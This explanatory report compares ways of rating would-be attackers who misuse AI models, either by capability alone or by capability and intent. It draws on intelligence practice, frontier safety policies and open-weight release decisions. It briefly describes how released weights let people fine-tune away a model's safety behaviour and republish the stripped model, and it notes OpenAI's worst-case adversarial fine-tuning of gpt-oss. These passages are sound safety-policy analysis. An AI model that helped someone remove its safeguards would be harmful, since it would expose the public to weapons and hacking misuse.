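# Rating AI Attackers by Capability Alone or by Capability and Intent

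## What do capability tiers and capability–intent ratings measure?

Threat assessment means judging who might cause harm, how much, and how likely they are to try. Intelligence and counterterrorism services usually assess both what an actor can do and what it wants to do. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) began assessing threats far more recently, because a capable model might help somebody write malicious software or grow a pathogen. They mostly rank possible attackers by resources alone. The choice of method matters most when a company decides whether to publish a model for anyone to download.

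Here, a threat actor is any person, group or state that might use an AI model to cause harm. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that releases open weights publishes those numbers for download. Under closed access, the developer keeps the weights and users send requests to its service. There are many arrangements in between, but Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public. While the weights are private, the developer can watch how people use the model, update its safety filters, close accounts or shut the system down. Once they are public, users can copy the model, train away its safety behaviour and share the result. The developer can't see this happening or recall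 the files, so it has to think about attackers before release.

The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is the risk this adds beyond what attackers can already do with existing tools. The baseline for that comparison is hard to set. Zhang recounts that before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, but open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about as well. The release therefore looks like a small step compared with what was available in August 2025, though it would look like a big one if there had been no other open models. The baseline also differs between attackers, because a state weapons laboratory, unlike an amateur, already employs people who know the biology. So a developer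 can't estimate marginal risk without some idea of who the attackers are.

### Capability and intent

Capability is what an actor can do with its skill, people, money, equipment and time. An outsider could, in principle, count most of these.

Intent here means the harm an actor wants to cause and would carry out, given the consequences it expects to face. In ordinary speech, the word can mean no more than a wish. For example, a government may want a rival's power grid to fail and have the hackers to do it. If it holds off because it expects the rival to identify it and retaliate, its present intent is low despite its hostile goal.

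This kind of restraint is called deterrence, and it comes from expecting that an attack would fail or bring punishment. The threat of punishment depends on attribution, the victim's ability to establish who carried out the attack with enough confidence to act on it. If the government came to believe that nobody could trace the attack, its intent would rise even though its goal hadn't changed. Punishment hardly matters to a sect whose members expect to die along with everyone else, so its goal and intent are nearly the same.

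### Singer's formula

The best-known way of joining the two factors is an equation that the American political scientist J. David Singer published in 1958:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Singer was writing about Cold War disarmament. *The origin of threat assessment* (Greenhough, 2016) says Singer's paper concluded that states should hand their weapons to the United Nations for safekeeping instead of dismantling them. The equation was useful in that setting because it showed that a rival could be made to look less threatening by shrinking its arsenal or by softening its intentions.

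Multiplying capability by intent means that an attacker needs both to count as a threat. If the two were added instead, a heavily armed ally would rate as a serious threat because of its weapons. British nuclear submarines could destroy American cities, but Washington doesn't plan its defences around them, and multiplying by an intent of zero gives them a threat rating of zero. Someone who wants to destroy a city but has only a kitchen knife also poses no threat to the city. *Rethinking Threat* (Vandepeer, 2011), a doctoral thesis on intelligence analysis, opens with a version of the rule by the intelligence scholar Richard Betts: "if either one is zero, the threat is zero."

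Under the formula T = C × I, if a new tool raises an actor's capability by ΔC and its intent stays the same, the threat rises by ΔC × I. The same tool therefore adds a lot of threat when the actor has strong intent and almost none when the actor has hardly any. This difference matters directly for the release of model weights, but a ranking by capability alone leaves out intent and so can't show it.

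Singer's formula uses the words "perception" and "estimated", so the product describes what an observer believes about an actor, and the observer can be wrong. Rating intent at zero is an especially strong claim. Greenhough's example of a threat that fell to zero through intent is the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union collapsed but the weapons remained. That is a fair account of how the 1990s looked from the West, but the arsenal was still there for any later government with different aims, and a government can change its aims much faster than it can build an arsenal.

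Analysts generally did not calculate a threat score from capability and intent. Vandepeer says intelligence services used the two factors to sort evidence, though others have since scored them. He thinks the model is too simple for groups such as terrorists.

### Where the idea came from

Singer gave a memorable form to something intelligence services were already doing. Vandepeer finds that British officials assessed both Germany's capabilities and its intentions in a 1928 paper. In 1947 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which pulls together assessments for ministers, titled a study *Soviet Interests, Intentions and Capabilities*. The American policy paper NSC-68, which went to President Truman in April 1950, set Soviet intentions and capabilities beside those of the United States. That November the Central Intelligence Agency produced an estimate called *Soviet Capabilities and Intentions*.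 These documents all came at least seven years before Singer's article.

Assessing threats by capability alone seems to be the older practice. Vandepeer cites the historian Michael Goodman, who describes early British intelligence as purely military, staffed by soldiers who wanted to know what an enemy could do and had no interest in its political intentions. That began to change in the mid-1920s.

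The early Cold War papers also show why it helps to keep capability and intent separate. Vandepeer cites Matthew Perl's comparison of American and British assessments from around 1950. The two countries agreed about Soviet capabilities but disagreed about Soviet intentions. The Americans inferred those intentions from communist ideology, while the British weighed several factors, above all the Soviet Union's past behavior. A single overall verdict from each country would have hidden that they disagreed only about intent.

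Both factors later entered law. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2023) defines foreign intelligence as information on the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations and persons, or on international terrorist activities. Vandepeer attributes this wording to the National Security Act of 1947. The definition is in that act, but the notes to the code show that Congress added it only in 1992, so it isn't evidence of how people thought in the 1940s. The Australian Government's *Intelligence Services Act 2001* (2001) uses almost the same phrase for the country's overseas intelligence service, its mapping and imagery agency, and its signals interception agency. Britain's 1994 act is a partial exception because it refers to the "actions or intentions" of people abroad and leaves out capability, as Vandepeer points out.

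These statutes specify what information agencies should collect, but they don't require anyone to multiply the factors or set how much weight each should get. They are decent evidence that two governments consider intent worth finding out, though they provide none about whether agencies do so reliably.

### A scale with no entry for intent

A capability tier ranks attackers by their resources and skill, regardless of what they want. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, built such a scale to judge who could steal a model's weights. Its five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, combine money, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access into one ranking, and each level includes the abilities of those below. OC1 is a hobbyist with limited security expertise, several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable lone professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten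 experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and RAND places famous criminal hackers, well-resourced terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees at this level. OC4 includes many foreign intelligence agencies, with a hundred specialists, a year and $10 million. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most, with a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scale unchanged and applies it to the theft of research know-how.

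RAND's scale still partly reflects intent. Its levels describe operations, so the same state can mount a cheap one or an expensive one, and how much it spends depends partly on how badly it wants the result. RAND also asked experts how feasible each method of attack was for each level, and told them to consider whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks. But the exercise assumes that every attacker wants the weights. This is a sensible assumption for someone designing defenses, just as a bank plans its vault assuming that robbers want the money.

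RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its weights are public. OC5 actors are far better than OC1 actors at breaking into a well-defended company, but downloading published weights doesn't require that skill. After a release, actors still differ in what they can do with the model, which a scale of skill at theft captures only roughly, and in what they want to do with it, which the scale doesn't cover. Zhang's own taxonomy, made for release decisions, divides capability more finely into technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. None of these six attributes covers motive. Many developers publish frontier safety policies, which are rules that specify which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Some of these policies describe attackers in similar terms.

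### Four actors, placed twice

Suppose a developer is worried about four actors. The first is a wealthy state with advanced laboratories, which refrains from mass killing because it expects retaliation. The second is a ransomware gang, which locks victims' computers and demands payment to unlock them. The third is an apocalyptic cell, a few people with little money who want to kill as many others as they can. The fourth is a bored amateur who likes to see what he can break.

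On a tier ladder, the state is at the top, followed by the gang, with its professional staff and steady income, then the cell, and finally the amateur.

A capability–intent matrix combines ratings of each actor's capability and intent. The simplest is a two-by-two grid of high or low capability and high or low intent. To simplify the comparison, this report counts the top half of the capability tiers as high capability and the bottom half as low. Intent is specific to a harm, so the grid needs a separate column for each one.

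| Actor | Place on the ladder | Grid position for mass killing | Grid position for extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy state | Top | High capability, low intent | High capability, low intent |
| Ransomware gang | Second | High capability, low intent | High capability, high intent |
| Apocalyptic cell | Third | Low capability, high intent | Low capability, low intent |
| Bored amateur | Bottom | Low capability, low intent | Low capability, low intent |

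The gang has low intent in the mass killing column because it is after money, and mass killing wouldn't earn it any. Intel (2015), in a paper that added motivation to its catalogue of attacker types, observed that profit-driven attackers generally take only what they can easily turn into cash. In the extortion column, the same gang has the worst position on the grid, worse than that of a state with vastly more resources.

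For mass killing, the cell rises from third place to tie with the state and the gang, since each is high on one factor and low on the other. Finer ratings of the low factors would break the tie. If the state's restraint is solid and the gang has no interest in mass killing, Singer's multiplication brings both scores close to zero, and the cell ranks first if it has any capability. If the state's restraint is unreliable, the state returns to first place. The grid is also crude about capability. A gang can buy servers and stolen passwords more easily than it can hire a virologist, so a stricter version would rate capability separately for each harm too.

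If the developer releases a model that does help with biological weapons, the state gains little, because its laboratories already have the knowledge. The gang and the amateur may gain a lot of capability, but they have no wish to use it for this purpose. The cell already has the intent, so if the model helps it enough, it becomes the first of these actors with both high capability and high intent. Whether a given model helps that much has to be tested. The developer also has to know that such a cell exists, or at least allow for one, because a group that no intelligence service has noticed can download the weights as easily as anyone else.

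## How do AI developers describe the attackers they plan for?

Frontier safety policies are the main place where AI developers describe the attackers they worry about. Zhang surveyed the twelve developers that had published one by April 21, 2026, and copied out every phrase describing an attacker who might use a model for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Eight of the twelve describe such an attacker. In the table, quotation marks show a developer's own words and the rest is paraphrase.

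| Developer | Attackers seeking such weapons | Hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | "Moderately skilled", with roughly an undergraduate's understanding |
| Anthropic | People with a science or engineering degree; small teams; "well-resourced and -staffed" actors | None |
| G42 | Someone with introductory biology; "a determined actor" | "A determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
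| Magic | A malicious actor, expert or not | A malicious expert; a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | Actors of low, moderate and high skill, from small cells to groups with "extensive resources" | Human expert teams, as a yardstick for effort |
| Microsoft | Someone with a science education; an expert with a PhD | From "low-skilled" to "well-resourced and expert" |
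| OpenAI | "Novice" actors; an expert; non-state actors; terrorists | "Unilateral actors"; professional hackers |

Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia have no entry for either kind of harm. The entry for xAI contains both "terrorists", credited to page 16, and "N/A". OpenAI's entry has the same word and page number, and an appendix on malicious users begins on page 16 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The word was probably copied from OpenAI's row into xAI's by mistake, in which case xAI names no attackers either.

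Nearly all of these descriptions specify a level of education, skill or money. Magic, a start-up, is unusually exact about its student hacker, but most of the others rely on adjectives. Zhang asks what makes someone an expert, what "well-resourced" means and where low skill ends and medium skill begins. The answers affect test results. For example, a tester has to consider the attacker's time and money when deciding whether a model passes if it succeeds once in five attempts or once in a hundred.

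The companies that say the most about the attackers they plan for tend to keep their best models' weights private. Zhang notes that DeepSeek and Minimax, two major Chinese developers of open models, have largely not described their attackers in public. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names Minimax, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the companies that signed an international safety pledge without publishing a framework.

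### Newer versions

A survey of policy wording goes out of date quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from 2026 alone. Zhang used version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from April, and the phrases in the survey table match that version, including "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", Anthropic's example of who might use a model to develop new biological or chemical weapons.

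Anthropic dropped that phrase in May. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, refers instead to "a well-resourced team". A model now meets the threshold if it lets such a team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example is a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities. This wording is much more useful to testers than the old one, but it still describes resources.

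Google DeepMind published a new version on April 17, four days before the survey's cut-off, but Zhang quotes the previous one. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and was still in use in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applies it to an upcoming model because the company couldn't rule out that the model's hacking abilities were "critical", the framework's top level.

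### Partial exceptions

A few phrases touch on what restrains or motivates attackers, most directly in Anthropic's policy. For its threshold on new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic says the security a developer needs depends on the strongest and most plausible attackers "not bound by a credible governance regime", meaning one that enforces safety rules across the industry. In the policy's section on automated research, Anthropic adds that actors under such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights.

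Under this rule, two organisations with equally good hackers could get different ratings because only one has accepted enforceable limits. This resembles deterrence because it counts restraint that comes from outside the actor. But the exception is narrow, since it concerns who might steal weights, depends on a regime that doesn't exist yet, and doesn't address what actors without such limits want.

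Meta's phrase goes less far. Zhang quotes the company as aiming to model "competent, incentivized adversaries whose capabilities reflect the specific deployment context". "Incentivized" gives every adversary a reason to attack, and the rest of the phrase is about capabilities. Magic's "malicious" and G42's "determined" likewise give every attacker a motive. If all attackers have the same motive, it can't affect how they are ranked.

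Google DeepMind considers some evidence about intent without describing anyone's motives. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), once a model crosses a threshold for misuse, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable based on factors including "the historical incidence and severity of related events". How often people have attempted an attack is some evidence of how many want to. But it also reflects capability, because a short record of biological attacks could mean that few people wanted to carry one out or that few were able to. Google DeepMind also considers this record only after the model has crossed the threshold, and it defines its thresholds by capability.

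### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang replaces the vague adjectives with a grid, rating each attacker on six attributes. Each attribute has five tiers except infrastructure, which has four.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into an existing AI service | Achieves things with AI that the field thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery and innovates |
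| Organisational capacity | One person, or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 or more that keeps its knowledge when people leave |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities built for the purpose |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Zhang bases some of the boundaries on records of real attacks. The boundaries for money come mainly from a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Nearly all of those plots cost less than $50,000, so they fall in the bottom two tiers. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which puts them in the middle tier. One source for the time boundaries is a set of 272 American terrorism cases, in which about one plot in five took ten days or less to plan.

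These figures all come from people who had already decided to attack. They are good evidence of how much money willing attackers have had, but they can't show what share of people with $50,000 would spend it on an attack. They also show that many people with a proven wish to kill would rank near the bottom by money.

Zhang's grid has no row for motive because all its attributes had to describe capacities. The method, borrowed from research on information systems, starts by fixing one overall characteristic from which all the attributes must follow. Zhang chose "the capacities that would be helpful to adversaries" who want to cause harm with AI, and a wish to kill isn't a capacity.

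I find this a little odd given the paper's introduction, which recommends learning from cybersecurity methods that study attackers' "strategies, objectives, and constraints".

The grid covers only the constraints. Zhang also modelled the technical tiers on STIX, a standard format for sharing information about hackers. Unlike the grid, STIX has separate labels for types of actor, such as "criminal" and "terrorist", which give at least a hint of motive.

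### Two sample profiles

Zhang fills in the grid for two hypothetical attackers. The first is a radicalized researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory and has pursued a plan for months on very little money. The grid lists some specific expertise, no organisation, restricted laboratory access, a budget under $1,000 and a time horizon of one to six months. The researcher's ideological commitment appears only in the accompanying text.

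One such researcher might hope to start an epidemic and another to make a few colleagues ill. The two could have identical ratings in all six rows, although the first is a far greater threat.

The second profile is a group of five criminals who want money. They have moderate funds and good technical skills but know little about their targets, and their time horizon is between a day and a week. Zhang again states the motive only in the prose, but here it affects a rating, because Zhang says the time horizon is short because the group wants a quick payoff. Zhang also pairs the researcher with weapons and the gang with hacking, which makes sense only because of what each of them wants.

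Zhang's ratings don't always fit the descriptions, so even a scale with written criteria leaves room for judgment. Zhang says the researcher has minimal experience with AI beyond consumer products, yet puts them in the second technical tier, which is for people who run models on their own systems. The gang rents its infrastructure but is placed in the tier for actors who own and control theirs. These may be mistakes, but the researcher's rating matters for open weights because it determines whether they are counted as able to run a downloaded model without help.

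As Zhang intends, the grid shows that the two attackers call for different tests, which labeling both "moderately capable" would hide. The researcher already knows the biology, so Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps with planning, using participants with doctoral training. The gang lacks knowledge of its targets, so the test should run over several sessions and measure how well the model supplies that knowledge.

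### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Guidance written specifically for open models is beginning to appear. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, bring together staff from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer formerly known as Zhipu AI. They ask which actors could realistically make use of a powerful open model, and give four types:

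- Ordinary users run models and tools that other people have published, without changing the weights.
- Skilled developers can modify a model using public tools and a single machine.
- Professional teams have the engineers to retrain a model fully and build larger systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's own.

The framework defines all four by skill and resources. Its wider "threat source" category includes malicious users but doesn't divide them by goal.

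Tse and colleagues think the interaction between the types matters more than any one of them. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download. This weakens the usual reason for ranking attackers by skill, since the least skilled can use the work of the most skilled. The effect is limited for the largest models, as noted elsewhere in the framework, because running them takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

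The framework also notes that an open release reaches all four types and can't exclude any of them, so it recommends a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones. Z.AI held back the weights of its own GLM-5.3 until vetted partners had tested it. The inability to exclude anyone is a sound reason for caution, and it means a developer can't select recipients by intent. But the expected harm still depends on how many people of each type want to do damage, and what kind, so a developer releasing open weights arguably has more reason to consider who is likely to use them.

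### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025 on capability. Before the release, its researchers acted as an attacker with a lot of expertise and computing power, and tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. Zhang puts large-scale work of this kind in the $1 million to $10 million tier.

The researchers then compared the altered model with existing open and closed models. On the biology test where gpt-oss came close to OpenAI's best closed model, the leading models of both kinds scored within five percentage points of the company's estimate for human experts. According to Zhang, the study concluded that a release could add some new biological capability. OpenAI judged that the model stayed below the "High" threshold in its framework and published it.

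The decision involved two attackers. The one who alters the model is skilled and rich, but the "High" threshold for biology is about novices. OpenAI defines it as meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that lets someone with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice could get this help from the altered model if the expert republished it. Neither attacker has a stated goal beyond misuse, and the comparison didn't require one.

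This approach makes sense because a developer can sometimes release a model without knowing anything about attackers' motives. If even a well-funded expert gets almost nothing from the model that existing models don't already provide, the gain in capability, ΔC, is close to zero, and so is the added threat, however much an attacker wants to do harm.

This works only when ΔC is small, because intent matters again after a large gain. Tse and colleagues warn that a series of small gains can raise the total risk substantially even when each release looks acceptable, and a comparison with the latest open model won't reveal this, because every release raises the baseline for the next.

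### The case for leaving intent out

The main practical advantage of tiers is that an evaluator can turn them into test conditions. Zhang explains how to do this for each attribute. An attacker's technical tier determines how hard the testers should work to get dangerous answers out of the model. If the attacker already knows part of the biology, the testers can supply that part, so that the model doesn't fail on a step where the attacker wouldn't need help. To represent a large organisation, several testers should work over many sessions. The attacker's money determines the computing budget for the test, and Zhang cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that models succeed more often at hacking tasks when that budget is larger. Tests with a small computing budget would therefore underestimate a rich attacker.

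The choice of participants matters just as much. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several leading AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices who had only internet search. Measuring how much the models help virologists would require a different trial. Readers can tell which group a trial's result applies to because the participants' training is on record.

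Evaluators can't test the effect of motive the way they test the effect of expertise, because they can recruit people with doctorates in microbiology but not people who want to start an epidemic. Paying participants to try hard would imitate some of an attacker's persistence, but the time and money rows already cover much of that. The model's ability to explain a laboratory procedure also doesn't depend on why someone wants to know, at least once its safeguards are removed.

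Leaving motive out also makes results easier to compare. Zhang proposes that developers file their attacker profiles in a public registry before they know the test results, as economists do with the plans for their trials. Two companies could agree on a profile of an attacker with a $50,000 budget and a month to work, even if they disagreed about how many such people want to build a weapon.

The other argument is that developers cannot easily find out what attackers want, since they have no informants or intercepted messages. This is a strong reason for a company not to make up its own estimates of intent, but a weaker one for leaving intent out entirely, because companies do have some sources. OpenAI says its risk assessments draw on information from the US government and its partners, where appropriate. Anthropic uses threat intelligence to track attempts to get around its safeguards. Tse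 and colleagues suggest that open-weight developers look at abuse of similar models on hosted services. All of these would miss a careful attacker who stays off hosted services and waits for the weights to be released.

Capability testing can be inconclusive. Zhang recounts that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic keeps that model's weights private. A developer that got the same result but planned to publish its model's weights would have to decide whether any such state wants these weapons badly enough to accept the consequences, and none of the six attributes would help it decide.

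## How are capability and intent combined into one rating?

Assessors who rate both capability and intent have to combine the two ratings to rank attackers by priority. Some pick the closest match from a set of standard profiles, some compare the evidence with written definitions, and others give each factor a number and multiply the numbers. The method can determine whether a deterred state or a small violent group ranks as the bigger threat.

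### Sandia's standard profiles

In 2007 Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, published a "generic threat matrix" for rating people who might attack a computer network or a physical site. *Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012) describes how analysts use it to assess threats to US government agencies. The matrix has eight rows, one for each threat level, and level 1 is the most dangerous. Some columns describe the attackers' commitment: intensity (how far they will go and what they will risk), stealth, and the time they can give to an attack. The rest describe their resources: technical staff, knowledge of computers and physical systems, and access to restricted places or networks. The analyst rates an attacker by picking the row that fits best, without doing any arithmetic.

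This works only if the attributes tend to rise together, and Mateski and colleagues assume that they do. They say that attackers with more technical staff necessarily have greater intensity, knowledge and access, and that attackers with only a handful of technical people won't have high intensity because they are "not likely to be self-sacrificing". This is hard to reconcile with their statement, two pages earlier, that no attribute inherently depends on another. The London bombings of July 2005 also appear to be a counterexample. According to Vandepeer, four men appear to have planned, funded and carried out that suicide attack themselves, and a matrix that assumes the attributes rise together has no row for such a group.

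Mateski and colleagues compare the Sandia matrix with Cyber Prep, a method from the American research nonprofit MITRE. Cyber Prep rates capability, intent and targeting separately, so it can describe an adversary with high capability and low intent. They suggest that defenders of the matrix could answer that capability and intent rise together, and that choosing among eight rows is much easier than searching through every combination. But if the two did rise together, a capability tier would already reflect intent, and nobody would need to rate intent separately.

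### NIST's separate scales

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, keeps the factors apart in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which it wrote for organisations protecting their computer systems. Assessors rate each adversary's capability, intent and targeting, meaning how deliberately it singles out the organisation. Each scale has five levels with scores of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10. These are the levels for intent:

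| Level | Score | What the adversary wants | Concern about detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 10 | To cripple or destroy a core function or the whole enterprise | Only where exposure would get in the way of its goals |
| High | 8 | To undermine critical parts of a core function, now or later | Very concerned |
| Moderate | 5 | To steal or alter specific sensitive information, or disrupt systems | Concerned |
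| Low | 2 | To obtain sensitive information or disrupt systems | None |
| Very low | 0 | To disrupt, deface or take over systems | None |

The bottom level of intent still describes someone who wants to do harm, so an assessor who multiplied the scores would give a zero rating to a vandal who defaces the organisation's website. NIST doesn't tell assessors to multiply the scores, and its template for adversaries puts the three ratings in separate columns.

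The scale also mixes ambition with caution. Attackers who don't care about being caught get the lowest ratings. This makes sense for computer intrusions, where a careful intruder can stay inside a network for months. It would work poorly for rating people who want to start an epidemic, because someone with no fear of capture is much harder to deter.

NIST's assessors later judge how likely an attack is to begin and how likely it is to do damage if it does. NIST lets each organisation choose whether to take the larger of these two likelihoods, take the smaller, use only one of them, take a weighted average, or apply its own rule. If the likelihoods score 8 and 2, taking the larger gives 8, taking the smaller gives 2 and an equally weighted average gives 5, so the same evidence can produce a high, low or moderate rating. NIST expects organisations to make their rule explicit, which lets readers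 see how the rating was reached.

### British threat levels

Analysts set Britain's national terrorism threat level by judgement, with no published formula. The UK Government's *Threat Levels* (2006) lists the four factors they weigh: available intelligence, terrorist capability, terrorist intentions, and timescale, meaning how close an attack might be. ProtectUK, a police website that gives security advice, still lists the same four. On September 22, 2026, the level was "severe", meaning an attack is highly likely, according to the banner above Counter Terrorism Policing's news release *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026).

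The definitions from 2003 to 2006 were more explicit about how capability and intent fit together. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, or ISC (2006), printed them in its report on the London bombings:

| Level | What analysts believed about terrorists |
|---|---|
| Negligible | They lack capability, intent or both |
| Low | They have little capability, little intent or little of both |
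| Moderate | They have some capability and an attack would fit their general intent, or they have the capability but their intent is "qualified by current circumstances" |
| Substantial | They have the capability, and an attack is within their current intent |
| Severe | They have an established capability and current intent |
| Critical | They have an established capability and are planning an attack within days, or two weeks at most |

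("Severe" had two grades, depending on whether analysts knew anything more about the nature of the threat.)

Under these definitions, the weaker factor mostly determines the level, so a very well-equipped group with little intent is still "low". If the two factors are multiplied instead, enough capability can make up for weak intent. The "moderate" level also includes capable actors held back by circumstances, which is close to a description of deterrence.

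The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), the government body that sets the threat level for international terrorism, moved to a simpler five-level scale in 2006. The Birmingham Post reported that the change merged the two grades of "severe" and removed "negligible".

### Word ladders

Trainers in nuclear security use "word ladders", which attach a short description to each rating so that different people mean the same thing by "high". One comes from an exercise that Sandia wrote for a course of the International Atomic Energy Agency, IAEA (2013), *Threat Assessment Methodologies*. Its ladder for intent runs as follows:

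| Rating | The group's intent |
|---|---|
| Very high | Has stated a desire to pursue radiological or nuclear terrorism |
| High | Is suspected of wanting to |
| Medium | Has stated a desire to damage the state by any means necessary |
| Low | Is not suspected of wanting to use such devices |
| Very low | Has stated that it has no desire to |

Trainees get a second ladder for the group's history of attacks and must write their own capability ladder. They then rate a fictional group, the Militant Armed Front. It has fewer than a hundred members, has expressed interest in weapons of mass destruction, and is rumoured to be recruiting a nuclear scientist. Two of its operatives have had extensive training on chemical and biological agents.

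The group's intent could reasonably be rated "very high" or "high". It has said it is interested in weapons of mass destruction, which include nuclear weapons, but the briefing doesn't mention a stated desire for nuclear terrorism specifically, and the scientist is only rumoured. Its history is a little easier to rate, because a member tried to assassinate a politician six months ago, and an unsuccessful attack within the past year earns a "high".

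The exercise then leaves trainees to decide how to combine intent, history and capability into one rating. The instructors' notes suggest asking groups with different ratings to explain their reasons, and stress that everyone should use the same ladder. Clear wording helps people agree on an actor's rung, but it can't determine how far apart the rungs are.

### Multiplying the scores

The US Department of Homeland Security did multiply in its Strategic Homeland Infrastructure Risk Assessment, or SHIRA, which compared terrorist threats to dams, banks and other infrastructure. French, Kim and Vasilev (2008), in *Threat-Based Approach to Risk*, who worked for a contractor that supported the department, explain the steps:

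1. Analysts rate a terrorist group's capability for a given type of attack from 0 to 4, with intermediate steps for its efforts to acquire that capability.
2. They rate the group's intent by the strength of the intelligence about it. They look first at its interest in the sector generally, and then at any interest in using that type of attack there.
3. The department gives each level a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies capability by intent to get a threat score.
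4. It multiplies the threat score by ratings of the target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack.

Many simpler methods rank capability and intent from 1 to 5. A deterred state might have capability 5 and intent 1, and a small hostile group might have capability 2 and intent 3. Multiplying the ranks gives the state 5 and the group 6, so the group comes first. But this treats level 5 as five times level 1, which nobody has established. If each level instead stands for ten times the one below, the five levels are worth 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the state comes first with 10,000 to the group's 1,000.

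| Actor | Capability rank | Intent rank | Product of the ranks | Product if each level is worth ten times the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterred state | 5 | 1 | 5 | 10,000 × 1 = 10,000 |
| Small hostile group | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |

A rank gives the order of the levels but not the distance between them. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10,000 puts them in the same order, so both scales are equally faithful to what the assessor judged. If switching scales changes which attacker is rated highest, that result depends on the numbering and not on the evidence. Mateski and colleagues quote the security specialist Andrew Jaquith as saying that numbers assigned to subjective scores are "functionally equivalent to ratings".

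Tenfold steps between capability levels are realistic for attackers. The budgets in RAND's five tiers run from $1,000 to $1 billion, each 10 or 100 times the one below it. Budget isn't the same as ability to do harm, but these gaps suggest that the levels of a capability scale can be very far apart.

The problem also affects estimates of how much threat a new AI model adds. With raw ranks, raising an actor's capability by one level adds the same amount whether the actor moves from 1 to 2 or from 4 to 5. If each level is instead worth ten times the one below it, the move from 4 to 5 adds a thousand times as much as the move from 1 to 2. A developer using ranks could therefore tell that a model helps someone, but not how much.

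French and colleagues say the department spaced SHIRA's values to reflect how far apart analysts judged the levels to be, so SHIRA doesn't multiply raw ranks. This is the right thing to attempt, though the result can be no better than the spacing.

SHIRA's scale for consequences shows how this can go wrong. Its top four levels for loss of life are fewer than 100 deaths, more than 100, more than 1,000 and more than 10,000, and it treats severity as rising in equal steps from one to the next. Suppose one attack is at the top level on every measure of harm and has a 10% chance of happening, while another is at the lowest of those four levels and has a 90% chance. SHIRA scores the first 10 out of 100 and the second 22.5, even though the first would kill more than 1,000 people on average and the second fewer than 90. French and colleagues say the levels reflect what decision-makers currently consider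 equally severe. A government can judge severity however it likes, but this scale treats 10,000 deaths as only four times as bad as a few dozen.

### Cox's objections

The best-known critic of these methods is the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, who published two papers on them in 2008. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, he showed that a grid of likelihood and severity can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Such grids perform worst when the more severe events are also the less likely ones. Cox called them "worse than useless" for these risks because they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

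One of his examples also applies to capability and intent. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, the grid counts anything above 0.5 as high, and every actor's two factors add up to 0.75, so that more capable actors are less willing to attack. Suppose also that an actor's threat is the product of the two factors. An actor with capability 0.4 and intent 0.35 is low on both, so the grid rates it as low, and its threat is 0.14. An actor with capability 0.7 and intent 0.05 is high on one, so the grid rates it as medium, but its threat is only 0.035. Under these assumptions, every actor the grid rates as medium is less of a threat than every actor it rates as low.

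An inverse relationship between capability and intent is a real concern for AI misuse, because powerful states have a lot to lose and the people most intent on mass killing have often been few and poor. Sandia's matrix is based on the opposite assumption, that more capable attackers are also more committed. Which assumption is closer to the truth probably varies with the type of attack, so neither is safe to build into a scale.

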